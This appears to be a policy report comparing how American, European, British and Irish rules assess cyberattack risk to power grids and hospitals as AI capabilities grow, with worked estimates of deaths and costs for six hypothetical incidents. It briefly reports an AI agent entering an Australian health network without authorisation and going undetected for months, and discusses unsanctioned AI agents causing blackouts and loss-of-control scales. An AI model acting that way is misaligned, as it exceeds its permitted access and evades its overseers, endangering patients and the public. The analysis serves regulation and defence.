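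Under the Trump administration's executive order on bulk power system equipment, the Energy Department can block a purchase only if it finds that the purchase involves a "covered foreign entity" and poses an undue or unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The order did not immediately prohibit any particular equipment, although some headlines called it a ban. For now, the covered entities are those tied to countries under certain US arms embargoes or sanctions, and the department can add others. The department must publish detailed rules by 24 December 2026, and it asked for comments by 9 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026).

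The order covers transmission lines of 69 kilovolts and above, power stations, large batteries, inverters, and control systems and their software, but not equipment used only in local distribution. The department can also require companies to monitor, disconnect or remove equipment already installed, though it isn't clear that the law allows this when an American utility owns the equipment outright. A similar order in 2020 led to one prohibition, on certain Chinese equipment serving critical defence sites, and the next administration revoked that prohibition.

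The Trump executive order on foreign-sourced bulk-power equipment addresses the supply chain, which NERC ranks as the top risk, and could reduce the chance that one manufacturer has hidden access to many sites. It would have done little about the factory-set passwords that attackers used in Poland. AI comes into the order mainly because data centres need so much electricity, which makes a successful attack more damaging, according to Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026).

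*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups support the order's aim but object that it restricts equipment based on where it comes from instead of what it can do. The objection has some merit, since attackers can send commands to badly protected American software but not to a foreign steel transformer core. As a compromise, *Securing the Bulk-Power System While Advancing Speed and Affordability* (Krejsa and Benich, 2026) suggests concentrating restrictions on control software and remote connections, and using ordinary quality checks to clear equipment that can't be programmed, such as battery cells. This would probably give more security for the money and make shortages of replacement parts less likely.

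### The European and British approaches

Besides its reporting rule, the EU's network code requires a shared assessment of the risk that cyberattacks pose to cross-border electricity. Associations of grid operators assess the risk for the whole EU, and further assessments follow for regions, countries and individual companies. The assessments use measures such as lost demand, lost generation, lost capacity to restart the grid, and the length and size of an outage. Companies above certain thresholds must then meet stricter requirements.

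The European method, like NERC's, leaves out financial damage. But it looks at effects across borders and explicitly includes the ability to restart the grid, which NERC dropped before its detailed scoring. The EU-wide assessment takes place every three years, which is slow if attackers' abilities change within months.

Britain's National Risk Register covers risks from floods to terrorism, so it also measures harm to people. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its impact and likelihood from one to five. The top impact score for deaths means more than 1,000 people killed. The register estimates the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents and natural disasters over five, because threats from people can change faster. Officials used to assess all the risks at fixed intervals but now update them as needed. The government treats AI mainly as a long-term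 "chronic" risk, which may make it harder to see how AI affects the chance of a particular blackout.

British regulators assess individual companies using the Cyber Assessment Framework, written by the National Cyber Security Centre. It sets out results a company should achieve, such as noticing an intruder, rather than a fixed list of equipment. The August 2025 version added more on attackers' methods and AI-related risks. The framework is easier to update than a CIP standard, but it depends more on inspectors' judgement.

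### Attackers who improve within months

The CIP tiers don't depend on an attacker's skill, so they don't go out of date as AI improves, the way a forecast could. A 1,500-megawatt plant matters just as much to the grid whoever attacks it. But leaving 20 small sites with lighter protection, as the tiers allow, is safe only if few attackers can disable all 20 at once. If AI makes such an attack easy, the regulator may need to lower the threshold or rate sites together when they share a supplier.

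NERC's ranking gives a type of attack with no precedent the lowest score for past incidents, and often for known methods too, however easy the attack has become. This helps utilities with limited staff focus on real risks rather than speculative ones, but the score may rise only after the first serious attack. NERC acknowledges that it lacked data for several criteria and that its scores are better read as high, medium or low than as exact ranks.

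AI models are improving faster than regulators act, which makes this worse. NERC published its review of low-impact sites in October 2022, and FERC approved the resulting standard in March 2026, nearly three and a half years later. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would have grown about tenfold in the 16 months between NERC's survey and November 2026. NERC ran that survey before any model had completed "Cooling Tower," so it is weak evidence about attackers today.

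NERC could update its risk scores more often than its standards, which can't change every few months because utilities need time to buy and install equipment. It could rescore its list of risks whenever a public test showed a large change in AI capability, such as a model reliably completing a simulated attack on control equipment. It could also ask which risks would grow most if one attacker could attack ten times as many sites. The risks from weak low-impact sites and unregistered operators would probably move up the list, while the risk of a physical attack with rifles would not.

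### Who pays for preparation

A utility that takes the risk seriously may still struggle to pay for preparing. Most American investor-owned utilities recover their costs through electricity rates that state regulators approve. The utilities generally have to show that their spending was prudent, and new costs can take a year or more to appear in customers' bills. They usually earn a profit on equipment but not on salaries, so they have more reason to buy a new firewall than to pay operators to practise running substations by hand.

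Utilities can justify mandatory spending more easily than voluntary spending, so preparation slows when standards lag behind the threat. CI Fortify's exercises, for example, are voluntary. In 2023 FERC allowed utilities to treat some voluntary cybersecurity expenses as investments and earn a return on them. But this applies only to the rates FERC regulates, mainly for transmission and wholesale power. Municipal utilities and cooperatives have no shareholders to reward, and their boards have to raise the money from customers. A wind farm selling into a competitive market may not be able to raise its price to cover these expenses.

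Preparing for an attack can cost little compared with the harm one would cause. Suppose a utility with 500,000 customers spends $5 million a year, or $10 per customer, preparing to run in isolation. If each account serves 2.4 people, a week without power for all of them would cost about $1.2 billion at GovAI's average of $143 per person per day. The preparation would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an outage by about 0.4 percentage points. It could also shorten outages from storms, which are much more common than attacks.

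It is hard to prove that the chance is that high. With no publicly known case in North America, a state regulator could reasonably ask why customers should pay. Security also competes with other needs. NERC's chief executive told Congress that the grid's central reliability problem is that demand is growing faster than supply (Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*). Utilities, like battery owners, bear only a small part of the cost of an outage, so they have less reason to prepare.

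Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has given network companies separate allowances for cybersecurity. Companies return what they don't spend and can ask for more as threats change. American states could set similar allowances for isolation exercises and spare equipment. Regulators would still have to check that the money bought real protection, for example by making a utility disconnect its control network for a day to see whether it could keep supplying power.

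## How health regulators assess the risk

Health regulators have no equivalent of NERC's megawatt-based tiers, such as a threshold for the number of hospital beds one failure could close. In the United States, the most detailed security rule for hospitals protects patient data. A hospital can comply with it and still know little about how long its staff could treat patients safely without computers.

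### What American hospitals have to estimate

| Rule or guidance | What an assessor has to estimate | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Threats to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of electronic patient data | Yes |
| Health department's performance goals | Nothing; the assessor checks whether certain practices are in place | No |
| FDA device requirements | How easily someone could exploit a flaw in a new device, and how badly it could hurt patients | The law is, but FDA's guidance isn't |
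| Medicare's emergency-preparedness rule | Which hazards could disrupt the hospital, and how it would keep working | Yes, for hospitals that take Medicare |
| Accreditation | Much the same, including how the hospital would manage for 96 hours without outside help | Only to keep accreditation |

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, touches on outages because it requires data to be available when staff need it. Hospitals must have plans for backups, disaster recovery and working in an emergency. But the emergency plan is meant to keep the data secure, and the rule doesn't specify how many hours care must continue.

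The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists its main requirements. At least once a year, hospitals would have to update their risk analysis, hire people to test their defences, and get written proof that suppliers handling patient data have certain safeguards. Hospitals can currently leave out some measures if they document why, and the proposal would end that option. They would also need written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Judging by the Black Book survey, even 72 hours might be too slow for many hospitals.

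None of this is in force. HHS now lists the revision as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be considering a narrower version. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains that a different HIPAA rule, published on 19 November 2026, mainly gives patients faster access to their records and leaves the Security Rule unchanged, although some people described it as a security update.

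HHS's *HPH Cybersecurity Performance Goals* list ten "essential" and ten "enhanced" practices. The essential ones include multifactor authentication, closing former employees' accounts, planning for recovery and assessing suppliers. Practising the response plan, keeping a full inventory of equipment and dividing up the network are only "enhanced". This ranking makes more sense for preventing common break-ins than for surviving one, because a plan that nobody has practised may not work. When HHS launched the goals in January 2024, it was also planning to set requirements for hospitals through Medicare and Medicaid, according to Healthcare Dive. Few hospitals could do without that income, so they would have had strong reason to comply. The goals are still voluntary, as are the broader ones for critical infrastructure that CISA updated in December 2025, according to AHA (2025).

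The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under section 524B, which Congress added to the law in 2022, manufacturers must show "reasonable assurance" that a new connected device is secure before they can sell it, according to Hogan Lovells. They must also list its software components and plan how to fix flaws found later. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what the agency expects. Its recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out.

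FDA's approach has two advantages over NERC's ranking of grid risks. FDA judges how easy a flaw is to exploit instead of relying on how often similar attacks have happened, and since 2023 it has recommended that manufacturers describe how an attack on their device could hurt many patients at once. But section 524B only covers devices submitted for approval since March 2023, and hospitals will keep using many older ones for years.

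Medicare's emergency-preparedness rule is the closest thing to a binding requirement for hospitals to keep operating in an emergency. Hospitals must assess all kinds of hazards, including cyberattacks and power failures, and normally run two exercises a year. They have some choice of scenario, so a hospital could practise for floods and never for working without computers. A hospital that keeps generator fuel on site must plan how to keep the power on, but the rule doesn't specify for how long. In 2023 the Joint Commission, the main accrediting body, advised hospitals to prepare for four weeks or more without critical technology, but didn't make this a condition of accreditation.

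Many hospitals rank hazards with a tool developed by the health care company Kaiser Permanente. A common version rates probability from 0 to 3 and adds up six severity ratings, also from 0 to 3:

risk = (probability ÷ 3) × (total severity ÷ 18)

On the tool's scale, a fairly bad cyberattack with a probability of 3 and a total severity of 12 scores 67%. The loss of power and computers across a whole city, with a probability of 1 and the maximum severity of 18, scores only 33%. This ranking helps a manager decide what to practise first. But it doesn't show that the second event might kill a hundred times as many people, because the second event's severity score can be at most 1.5 times the first's.

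### Records exposed and hours of safe care

The same attack can get very different ratings in a privacy assessment and a continuity assessment. The 2021 attack on Ireland's national health service, the HSE, affected 90,936 people, according to The Irish Times (2026). The Change Healthcare breach affected about 2,000 times as many people, but the Irish attack shut down most of the country's health IT for weeks.

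Suppose an American hospital with 150 beds holds 300,000 patient records, and its managers are assessing the risk of two kinds of attack. In one, thieves copy all the records, but every system keeps working. In the other, attackers lock the systems for up to five days without copying anything.

In a privacy assessment, the theft looks far worse than the lockout. If the theft has a 5% chance of happening each year, the hospital can expect to expose an average of 15,000 records a year, while the lockout exposes none. A careful assessor would still record the lockout as a loss of availability, but wouldn't have to work out how it would affect patients.

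A continuity assessment starts with each service and asks how long it can run safely without IT. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Service | Safe hours without IT | Hours to restore it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke scans | 1 | 24 | 23 |
| Laboratory results | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| Medication orders | 24 | 72 | 48 |
| Patient records | 48 | 120 | 72 |

A gap means that the hospital needs another plan, not that patients get unsafe care for all those hours. For stroke patients, an agreement with a neighbouring hospital might be enough. If 90 older patients were in the hospital when the attack began, Neprash and colleagues' estimate of a 1.27-percentage-point rise in the death rate would imply about one extra death. The theft would create no gap in any of the four services.

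The two assessments can also lead to different purchases. A read-only copy of the records might double the time a hospital can run safely without its main system to 96 hours, which would cut the gap from 72 hours to 24. But the copy would also add to the risk in a privacy assessment, because it is another place from which someone could steal 300,000 records. Other measures, such as a second login check, would be justified under both assessments, because the same break-in can lead to theft or a lockout.

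The number of hours a hospital can run safely without its systems is the hardest part to estimate. Managers mostly have to guess unless their staff have worked without the systems before. A regulator could get better estimates by requiring a drill in which staff do so.

### Official guidance on AI

None of these American rules has specific requirements for AI-conducted attacks or for AI agents that work inside hospitals. Existing duties still apply, so if an agent can read or change electronic patient data, the hospital should include it in its Security Rule risk analysis. HHS made this point about AI tools when it proposed the stricter rule in 2025. But an assessor who checks only what data an agent can see might overlook whether it can change a drug order, which is more dangerous.

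In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers data security, monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety problems. Ireland's health-quality regulator, HIQA, published the country's first national guidance on using AI safely in health and social care in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026) reports HIQA's concern that staff could lose skills. A hospital whose staff have stopped practising a task by hand would also find it harder to switch the AI off during an attack.

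The EU's AI Act will add binding cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI, including AI in many medical devices, but they won't apply to such devices until August 2028.

Guidance on AI-enabled attacks is mostly general. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and attacks that use it. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, but that seems less likely to hold since the break-in at Hugging Face.

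Hospitals are moving ahead with AI agents without waiting for rules. Bettelheim reports that 88% of the health officials in the Imprivata survey expected AI agents to work with at least some autonomy. The survey recommends that hospitals define what an agent may do once it has access, as well as who or what can have access. This seems right, and a regulator could check it by asking each hospital to list the orders, passwords and records its agents can change.

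Regulators also depend on developers to tell them about incidents. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health-programme network in June 2026, but the company said it didn't detect this until August. According to The Irish Times, Australia's prime minister said the company first emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, and the message took five days to reach the government's cyber department. If an agent had altered hospital orders instead, a three-month delay could have been very dangerous.

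### How the EU and Britain assess hospitals

The EU's NIS2 directive comes closer to treating continuity as a security duty in its own right. It generally covers hospitals with at least 50 staff and requires them to manage risks from all hazards, including through backups, crisis planning and checks on suppliers. It doesn't specify a number of hours either, and it takes effect through national laws, which member states have been slow to pass. Only six of the 27 had passed theirs by January 2025, according to The Record. Ireland still hadn't finished by November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *IRISSCON 2026 puts preparedness for cyberattacks and hybrid threats in focus* (2026).

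The EU also has an action plan for hospitals, which the European Commission launched in January 2025. Health-ISAC (2025) describes it as a long list of proposed actions for EU bodies, governments and companies. It includes an annual assessment of how mature the health sector's cybersecurity is, according to the Commission's *A healthcare sector resilient to cyber threats*. The assessment could be valuable, because "a large majority of hospitals have never done a security risk assessment," according to Christiane Kirketerp de Viron, a Commission official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *EU To Launch New Support Centre by 2026 to Boost Healthcare Cybersecurity*.

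The plan's best-known part is a support centre at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The centre plans to issue near-real-time threat warnings, among other services. But The Record reports that it will provide guidance and a catalogue of services and won't offer support itself, so a hospital under attack would still need help from elsewhere. ENISA has also updated its advice to hospitals on buying secure products.

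In Britain, NHS organisations assess themselves every year with the Data Security and Protection Toolkit. Mondaq's *Healthcare, Resilience And Critical National Infrastructure* lists the toolkit and the Cyber Assessment Framework, which British energy regulators use, among the specific cybersecurity requirements for NHS organisations. For large NHS bodies, the toolkit now follows the framework, so assessors look at results, such as restoring essential services from backups, and independent auditors check some of the answers. This is better than asking whether a recovery document exists, but it still rates the organisation's defences without estimating how many patients an attack would hurt.

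### Ireland's 2025 assessment

Ireland estimates the risk to its health sector as a whole. Its National Cyber Security Centre published the *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* on 2 December 2025, according to the law firm Matheson. Officials considered reasonable worst-case scenarios and rated each sector on how likely a successful attack was and how bad the effects would be.

Officials kept the likelihood for health at "real possibility", a 36–55% chance over the assessment period. If that period were three years, the time between the 2022 and 2025 assessments, the chance would be roughly 14–23% a year. They raised the expected impact from the upper end of "moderate" to "significant" because health services rely more on digital records, appointments and referrals than they did in 2022. "Significant" means severe effects across the country, with a high likelihood that they spread to other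 sectors.

Officials had already set the likelihood high after the attack on the HSE, which the assessment wrongly dates to 2022, and they judged that the rating was still correct. The unchanged rating therefore isn't evidence that AI has made no difference. They raised the likelihood for energy, where more equipment is now connected, and for water, which moved from "unlikely" to "real possibility". The impact scale doesn't measure deaths or how long hospitals would be disrupted, so a "significant" attack might or might not pass a threshold such as California's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

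The HSE has invested heavily since 2021. Its head of security, Neal Mullen, said in 2026 that it would be better equipped to handle a similar attack, according to The Irish Times. In June that year, HSE systems went down after an attack on a company that stores data for it. *HSE computer systems down after cyber attack on third party* (Maguire, 2026) reports that staff couldn't use email or the internet. Better security at the HSE would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

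### Who assesses the loss of many hospitals at once?

Hospitals generally assess their suppliers one contract at a time, which can hide a shared weakness. Suppose 30 hospitals each send 1,000 tests a day to the same laboratory company. If it fails, they all plan to use the same second laboratory, which could take 5,000 extra tests a day. Each plan looks sound by itself, but the second laboratory could serve only five of the hospitals at once, so someone has to review all 30 plans together to find the problem.

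In the United States, regional coalitions of hospitals and emergency agencies probably come closest to doing this. They plan for events that overwhelm one hospital, but a national claims processor is far beyond their scope. HHS leads federal work on the health sector's security, but none of the rules above requires it to estimate how losing a particular supplier would affect patients.

Two bills in Congress would help. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity*, the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, which two senators reintroduced in September 2026, would set stricter standards for organisations that HHS considers systemically important. It would also require organisations to stress-test how well they could recover. The Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act passed the Senate unanimously on 1 October but still needs House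 approval. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted* (Greig, 2026) reports that it would require HHS and CISA to write a joint plan for significant incidents. The stress tests look more useful for this problem, provided HHS tests hospitals and their shared supplier together.

European governments have more of the necessary measures in place. NIS2 allows EU bodies and national authorities to assess critical supply chains jointly, though it doesn't require them to start with health care. Ireland's assessment explicitly covers failures that spread from one organisation to others and, according to the law firm William Fry, warns against relying too heavily on a single supplier. Britain's National Risk Register includes a cyberattack on the health and social care system. But NHS England's charter for suppliers is voluntary, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill,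 which would let regulators designate critical suppliers, was still in Parliament in October 2026.

None of these is a published estimate of how many patients would die if a particular supplier failed for a month. A health ministry could start by asking suppliers how many hospitals depend on them and how quickly another company could take over, which wouldn't require forecasting what AI will be able to do.

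### What small hospitals can afford

Watching a network for intruders day and night takes about five full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours. At $120,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year, which many small hospitals can't afford. Ten hospitals could share a team for $60,000 each, but the team would be another shared supplier, and an intruder might use its access to reach all ten.

The Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act would give rural and urban safety-net hospitals $800 million over two years. If 2,000 hospitals shared it equally, each would get $200,000 a year, a third of the cost of its own round-the-clock team. The act would also require these hospitals to pay new annual fees and hire independent auditors. The Senate-passed bill would create grants for non-profit hospitals and rural clinics, among others, and the EU plan includes vouchers for small and medium-sized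 hospitals. Some US states, including Utah and Missouri, are spending rural health funding on risk management and security training as well as AI, according to Bettelheim.

Small hospitals can still afford some of the most useful preparation. A four-hour exercise without computers for 100 staff would cost about $24,000 in wages, at $60 an hour. It would give the hospital a much better idea of how long it could operate safely without computers, and it would be just as useful if the next outage came from a failed software update rather than an attack. For a rural hospital, the exercise should also cover where patients would go if it had to close, since the nearest alternative may be an hour away.

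## Six hypothetical incidents measured against the thresholds

The six hypothetical incidents take place in the United States and range from an intrusion that interrupts no service to a week without power for 100 million people. Most inputs are national averages, so the results could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### The power company incidents

In the mildest incident, an AI agent gets into a utility's office network and staff remove it. Nobody loses power or dies, and the only cost is the investigation and cleanup.

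For the three blackouts, the sums use 2.5 people per customer account, GovAI's average of $143 per person-day, and the earlier estimate of 9 to 22 deaths per million person-days:

- 500,000 customers for six hours: 500,000 × 2.5 × 0.25 days = 312,500 person-days, which gives about $45 million and 3 to 7 deaths.
- One million customers for three winter days: 1,000,000 × 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 million person-days, which gives about $1.07 billion and 70 to 165 deaths.
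- 100 million people for a week: 100 million × 7 = 700 million person-days, which gives about $100 billion and 6,000 to 16,000 deaths.

The higher death estimate for the winter blackout is probably more accurate because it comes from the 2021 Texas storm, though it includes some deaths that the storm caused in ways other than cutting power.

The flat rate of $143 is a simplification because it treats every hour of a blackout the same. Standard values are common in this kind of work, and the *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, includes one for lost electric service. But RMI, a clean-energy non-profit, argues that the usual methods miss losses that compound while the grid stays down, such as spoiled medicine and transport problems far outside the blackout area, according to The Star's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think*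 (2026).

The three-day blackout would cost about $610 million instead of $1.07 billion under the earlier illustrative pattern, in which the cost starts at $50 per person and rises by $31 a day.

The $243 billion version of the Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario affects 93 million people, and Fortune (2015) describes it as a blackout of about four days. That comes to roughly $650 per person-day, more than four times GovAI's average. The cost ranges in the table below therefore run from $50 per person-day, the top of the range that Knake's figures imply for the 2003 blackout, to $650.

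### The hospital incidents

To measure the two hospital incidents, we need to estimate how many patients a typical hospital has. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026), the 5,121 community hospitals, which include most ordinary hospitals, have 775,297 staffed beds and admit about 33.6 million patients a year. The average community hospital therefore has about 150 beds and admits about 250 patients every two weeks. If patients stay for five and a half days on average, about 100 are there at any time.

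Suppose a chain of 40 such hospitals loses its records for two weeks. About 4,000 patients are in its beds when the attack begins. Neprash and colleagues found in their working paper that patient numbers at attacked hospitals took two to three weeks to recover, so assume that admissions fall by a fifth for the whole outage. That adds 8,000 patients. If half of all these patients are 65 or over, the extra deaths are roughly:

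- 2,000 older patients already in hospital × 1.27% = 25
- 2,000 younger patients already in hospital × 0.2% = 4
- 4,000 older patients admitted during the outage × 0.5% = 20
- 4,000 younger patients admitted during the outage × 0.13% = 5

The total is about 55 extra deaths. The rates for older patients come from the Medicare studies. The rates for younger patients are guesses, based on the assumptions that 1% would normally die and that the attack raises this by a similar proportion as for older patients. A plausible range is about 10 to 80. The low end uses the bottom of the statistical interval and assumes no extra deaths among new admissions, where the evidence is weaker.

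SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate of 42 to 67 Medicare deaths from ransomware between 2016 and 2021, below the newer estimate of 69 to 76. Scaling the total down to match would give about 40 deaths.

The working paper estimates that an average attacked hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue, not counting legal fees or the cost of investigating the attack. At that rate, 40 hospitals would lose about $60 million. Even if all 40 earned nothing for two weeks, they would lose about $350 million, based on the paper's average revenue of $4.4 million per hospital per week.

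In the other hospital incident, attackers disable a supplier to 500 hospitals for two weeks. These hospitals are about a tenth of the country's community hospitals and have 50,000 patients in their beds, with another 125,000 due to arrive. If losing the supplier were as dangerous as losing the records, about 675 people would die. It would almost certainly be less dangerous, but no study has measured how much less. If it did a tenth of the harm per patient, there would be about 70 deaths and $75 million in lost revenue. The toll would depend heavily on what the supplier provides.

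### The results

The severity levels in the table are judgements, because the US scale has no numerical thresholds. The last column is based only on the size of the harm, without any conditions about AI's part in it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53.

| Incident | People affected | Extra deaths | Cost | US severity level | Catastrophe thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
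| AI agent in a utility's office network | None | 0 | Clean-up only | 1–2 | None |
| 500,000 customers, six hours | 1.25 million | 3–7 | $45 million ($16–200 million) | 3 | None |
| One million customers, three winter days | 2.5 million | 70–165 | $1.07 billion ($0.4–4.9 billion) | 4 | SB 53, on deaths |
| 40 hospitals without records, two weeks | 12,000 patients | 55 (10–80) | $60–350 million | 3–4 | SB 53, borderline |
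| Supplier to 500 hospitals, two weeks | 175,000 patients | 70 (0–675) | $75 million (up to $750 million) | 4 | SB 53, depending on the supplier |
| 100 million people, one week | 100 million | 6,000–16,000 | $100 billion ($35–455 billion) | 5 | SB 53; OpenAI, on deaths; Saeri and colleagues, borderline |

The winter blackout probably doesn't exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Its total cost is about $1.07 billion, but the law counts only property damage, which would be about $107 million if it made up a tenth of the total. Even if lost output counted, the blackout would exceed the threshold only narrowly. Restoring power five hours earlier would bring the cost below $1 billion, and so would assuming 2.3 people per account instead of 2.5.

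The same blackout more clearly meets the threshold for deaths, provided that officials accept an estimate of excess deaths. After the Texas storm, the official count was about a third of the estimate. With a similar undercount, officials would record between 25 and 58 deaths, which could be above or below the threshold.

The hospital chain attack affects about 12,000 patients, compared with 2.5 million people in the winter blackout, and may cost less than a tenth as much. It could still reach the same legal threshold because each patient faces a much greater risk. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 26 deaths would be enough if the attack also seriously injured 26 other patients.

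The three to seven deaths in the six-hour blackout would exceed the EU's threshold of one death for a "serious incident", but they would probably go undetected. About 90 of the 1.25 million people affected would normally die over three days, and that number often varies by ten through chance. García-García and colleagues estimated that deaths in Spain rose by 84 and 83 on the two days after the 2025 blackout. About 1,160 people would normally have died there each day, so the increase was much easier to detect.

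The week-long blackout is borderline in the survey by Saeri and colleagues because its cost is right at the survey's financial threshold. The survey also has a third test, which Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes as "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Some experts would probably say that a blackout across nearly a third of the country meets this test.

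At the Lloyd's rate of $650 per person-day, the blackout would pass OpenAI's threshold on cost as well as on deaths. The oddest result comes from CISA's draft reporting form, which rates a loss of service for exactly seven days as only "moderate" by duration, the same as a two-day outage in one town. A single recognised death would raise the rating to "critical".

### The same blackout with a different role for AI

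Now keep the winter blackout the same, with the same deaths and cost, and change only what AI did.

The blackout falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk if a person used AI to write some of the code, but clearly meets it if an AI agent acted without instruction.

If AI agents did most of the work for people, whether the oversight was "meaningful" would depend on how closely those people supervised them. Approving each major step would probably be enough, but setting a goal and returning three days later probably wouldn't.

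The European Commission's draft causation test would also distinguish the three cases if the blackout happened in Europe and the AI system fell under the rules for high-risk systems. In the case where AI wrote the code, a competent attacker could probably have written it without AI, so officials might not attribute the deaths to the AI. In the case where agents did most of the work, officials would have to judge whether the same people could have carried out the attack without the agents. In the unsanctioned case, the attack would not have happened without the AI.

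Stix and colleagues' scale would probably cover only the unsanctioned attack. A blackout that killed perhaps 165 people would then fall in the lowest degree, "deviation", because $1.07 billion is below the scale's boundary of about $1.4 billion. At the Lloyd's rate, the same blackout would count as "bounded" loss of control.

AI's role doesn't affect the US severity level, which depends mainly on the harm. The blackout doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because 165 deaths are too few, whatever caused them.

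The week-long blackout could therefore kill thousands of people without meeting SB 53's definition. Yet even a single injury in the six-hour blackout would be reportable if a developer had lost control of the agent that caused it.

Keeping the harm fixed isolates the legal question, but AI could also change the harm. Murray and colleagues' models suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Better help with causing damage could make an outage larger or longer, but their figures are too uncertain to show whether it would turn a six-hour blackout into a three-day one.

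### What moves a blackout across the line

The six-hour blackout passes none of the catastrophe thresholds. In mild weather, at the Spanish rate, it would cause about three deaths. Reaching 50 deaths would take about 18 times as many person-days without power.

A longer blackout seems the easiest way to reach the threshold. The same 500,000 customers would have to lose power for about four and a half days. If the blackout still lasted six hours, it would have to affect about 9 million customers. Both outages add up to the same number of customer-hours, but one large company's failed recovery could cause the first, while the second would have to hit a very large utility or cascade across several.

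Hitting more sites helps an attacker only if many customers depend on them. According to the Center for AI Safety, attackers hit more than 100 US water facilities in July 2026, 30 of them in Minnesota. Attackers can therefore reach 100 small sites, but 100 electric utilities with 5,000 customers each would serve only 500,000 customers in total.

Season alone can't bring the six-hour blackout to the 50-death threshold. At the Texan death rate, it would cause about seven deaths instead of three. But severe cold would shorten the time needed to reach 50 deaths from four and a half days to about 44 hours. The effect of summer heat is less clear. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* notes that the same heat can be more dangerous in early summer than in late summer, when people have had time to adapt.

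Even at the mild-weather rate, the winter blackout would cause about 70 deaths, which is still above 50, although the Spanish estimate is uncertain enough that the number could be far lower. At the Texan rate, the toll would stay below 50 if everyone's power were restored within about 22 hours.

Backup power matters most for people in hospitals and nursing homes. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that Florida nursing-home residents whose homes lost power after Hurricane Irma had higher odds of dying, by about 25% within a week and about 10% within 30 days. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water in the 2021 storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* linked these losses to a death rate 0.13% higher (interval 0.03% to 0.23%), which seems to be in percentage points per week.

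The winter blackout would cover an area with about 9,000 nursing-home residents. If all their homes lost power and that estimate applied, about 12 more residents would die each week the effect lasted. Those deaths would rarely determine whether the blackout's death toll passed 50.

The area would also have about 38 hospitals. If each had only one generator, and breakdowns were as common as NREL's two-week estimate implies, about two hospitals would lose power within three days. Those two would have about 200 patients, and a quarter of them would have to die to add 50 deaths. Backup power matters more where patients have nowhere else to go. FEMA's *Hospital Generator Pre-Calculated Benefit for HMA Programs* values a generator project at $12.62 per square foot of hospital in rural areas, compared with $6.95 in urban ones.

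At higher thresholds, the number of people affected matters more than the duration. To reach the $10 billion that GovAI suggests as a trigger, the winter blackout would have to last 28 days for the same number of customers, or affect about 9.3 million customers for three days. The larger, shorter outage looks more plausible, since the 2003 cascade affected 50 million people.

### What moves a hospital attack across the line

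In this simple model, the death toll from the hospital chain attack depends more on the number of hospitals hit than on the length of the outage, because more than half of the estimated deaths are among patients already in hospital when the attack began. Doubling the outage to four weeks would raise the toll from about 55 to about 80, while doubling the number of hospitals would raise it to about 110. A one-week outage would still cause about 40 deaths. The model probably understates the benefit of a very quick recovery, because it applies the same added risk to patients already in hospital however long the outage lasts.

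At these rates, an attack on about 37 average hospitals would cause 50 deaths. An attack on a chain of 30 would cause fewer than 50 unless its hospitals were larger than average or the attack were unusually severe. The working paper's higher estimate for severe attacks, a rise in the death rate of up to 1.87 percentage points for older patients already in hospital, would add about 12 deaths to the 40-hospital case. A winter attack might also cause more deaths if the wards and neighbouring hospitals were already full, but none of these studies measures that.

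The hospital equivalent of backup power is a way to keep working without the main computers. If a read-only copy of the records halved the extra risk to patients, the chain's expected toll would fall to about 27. Such a copy would probably reduce the toll more than restoring the system a week sooner.

The death toll in the supplier case depends most on how well hospitals can manage without the supplier. With 500 hospitals affected, deaths would reach 50 if losing the supplier did just 7% as much harm per patient as losing the records. A second laboratory that could take the urgent tests might keep deaths below 50, even if the first stayed closed for the full two weeks.
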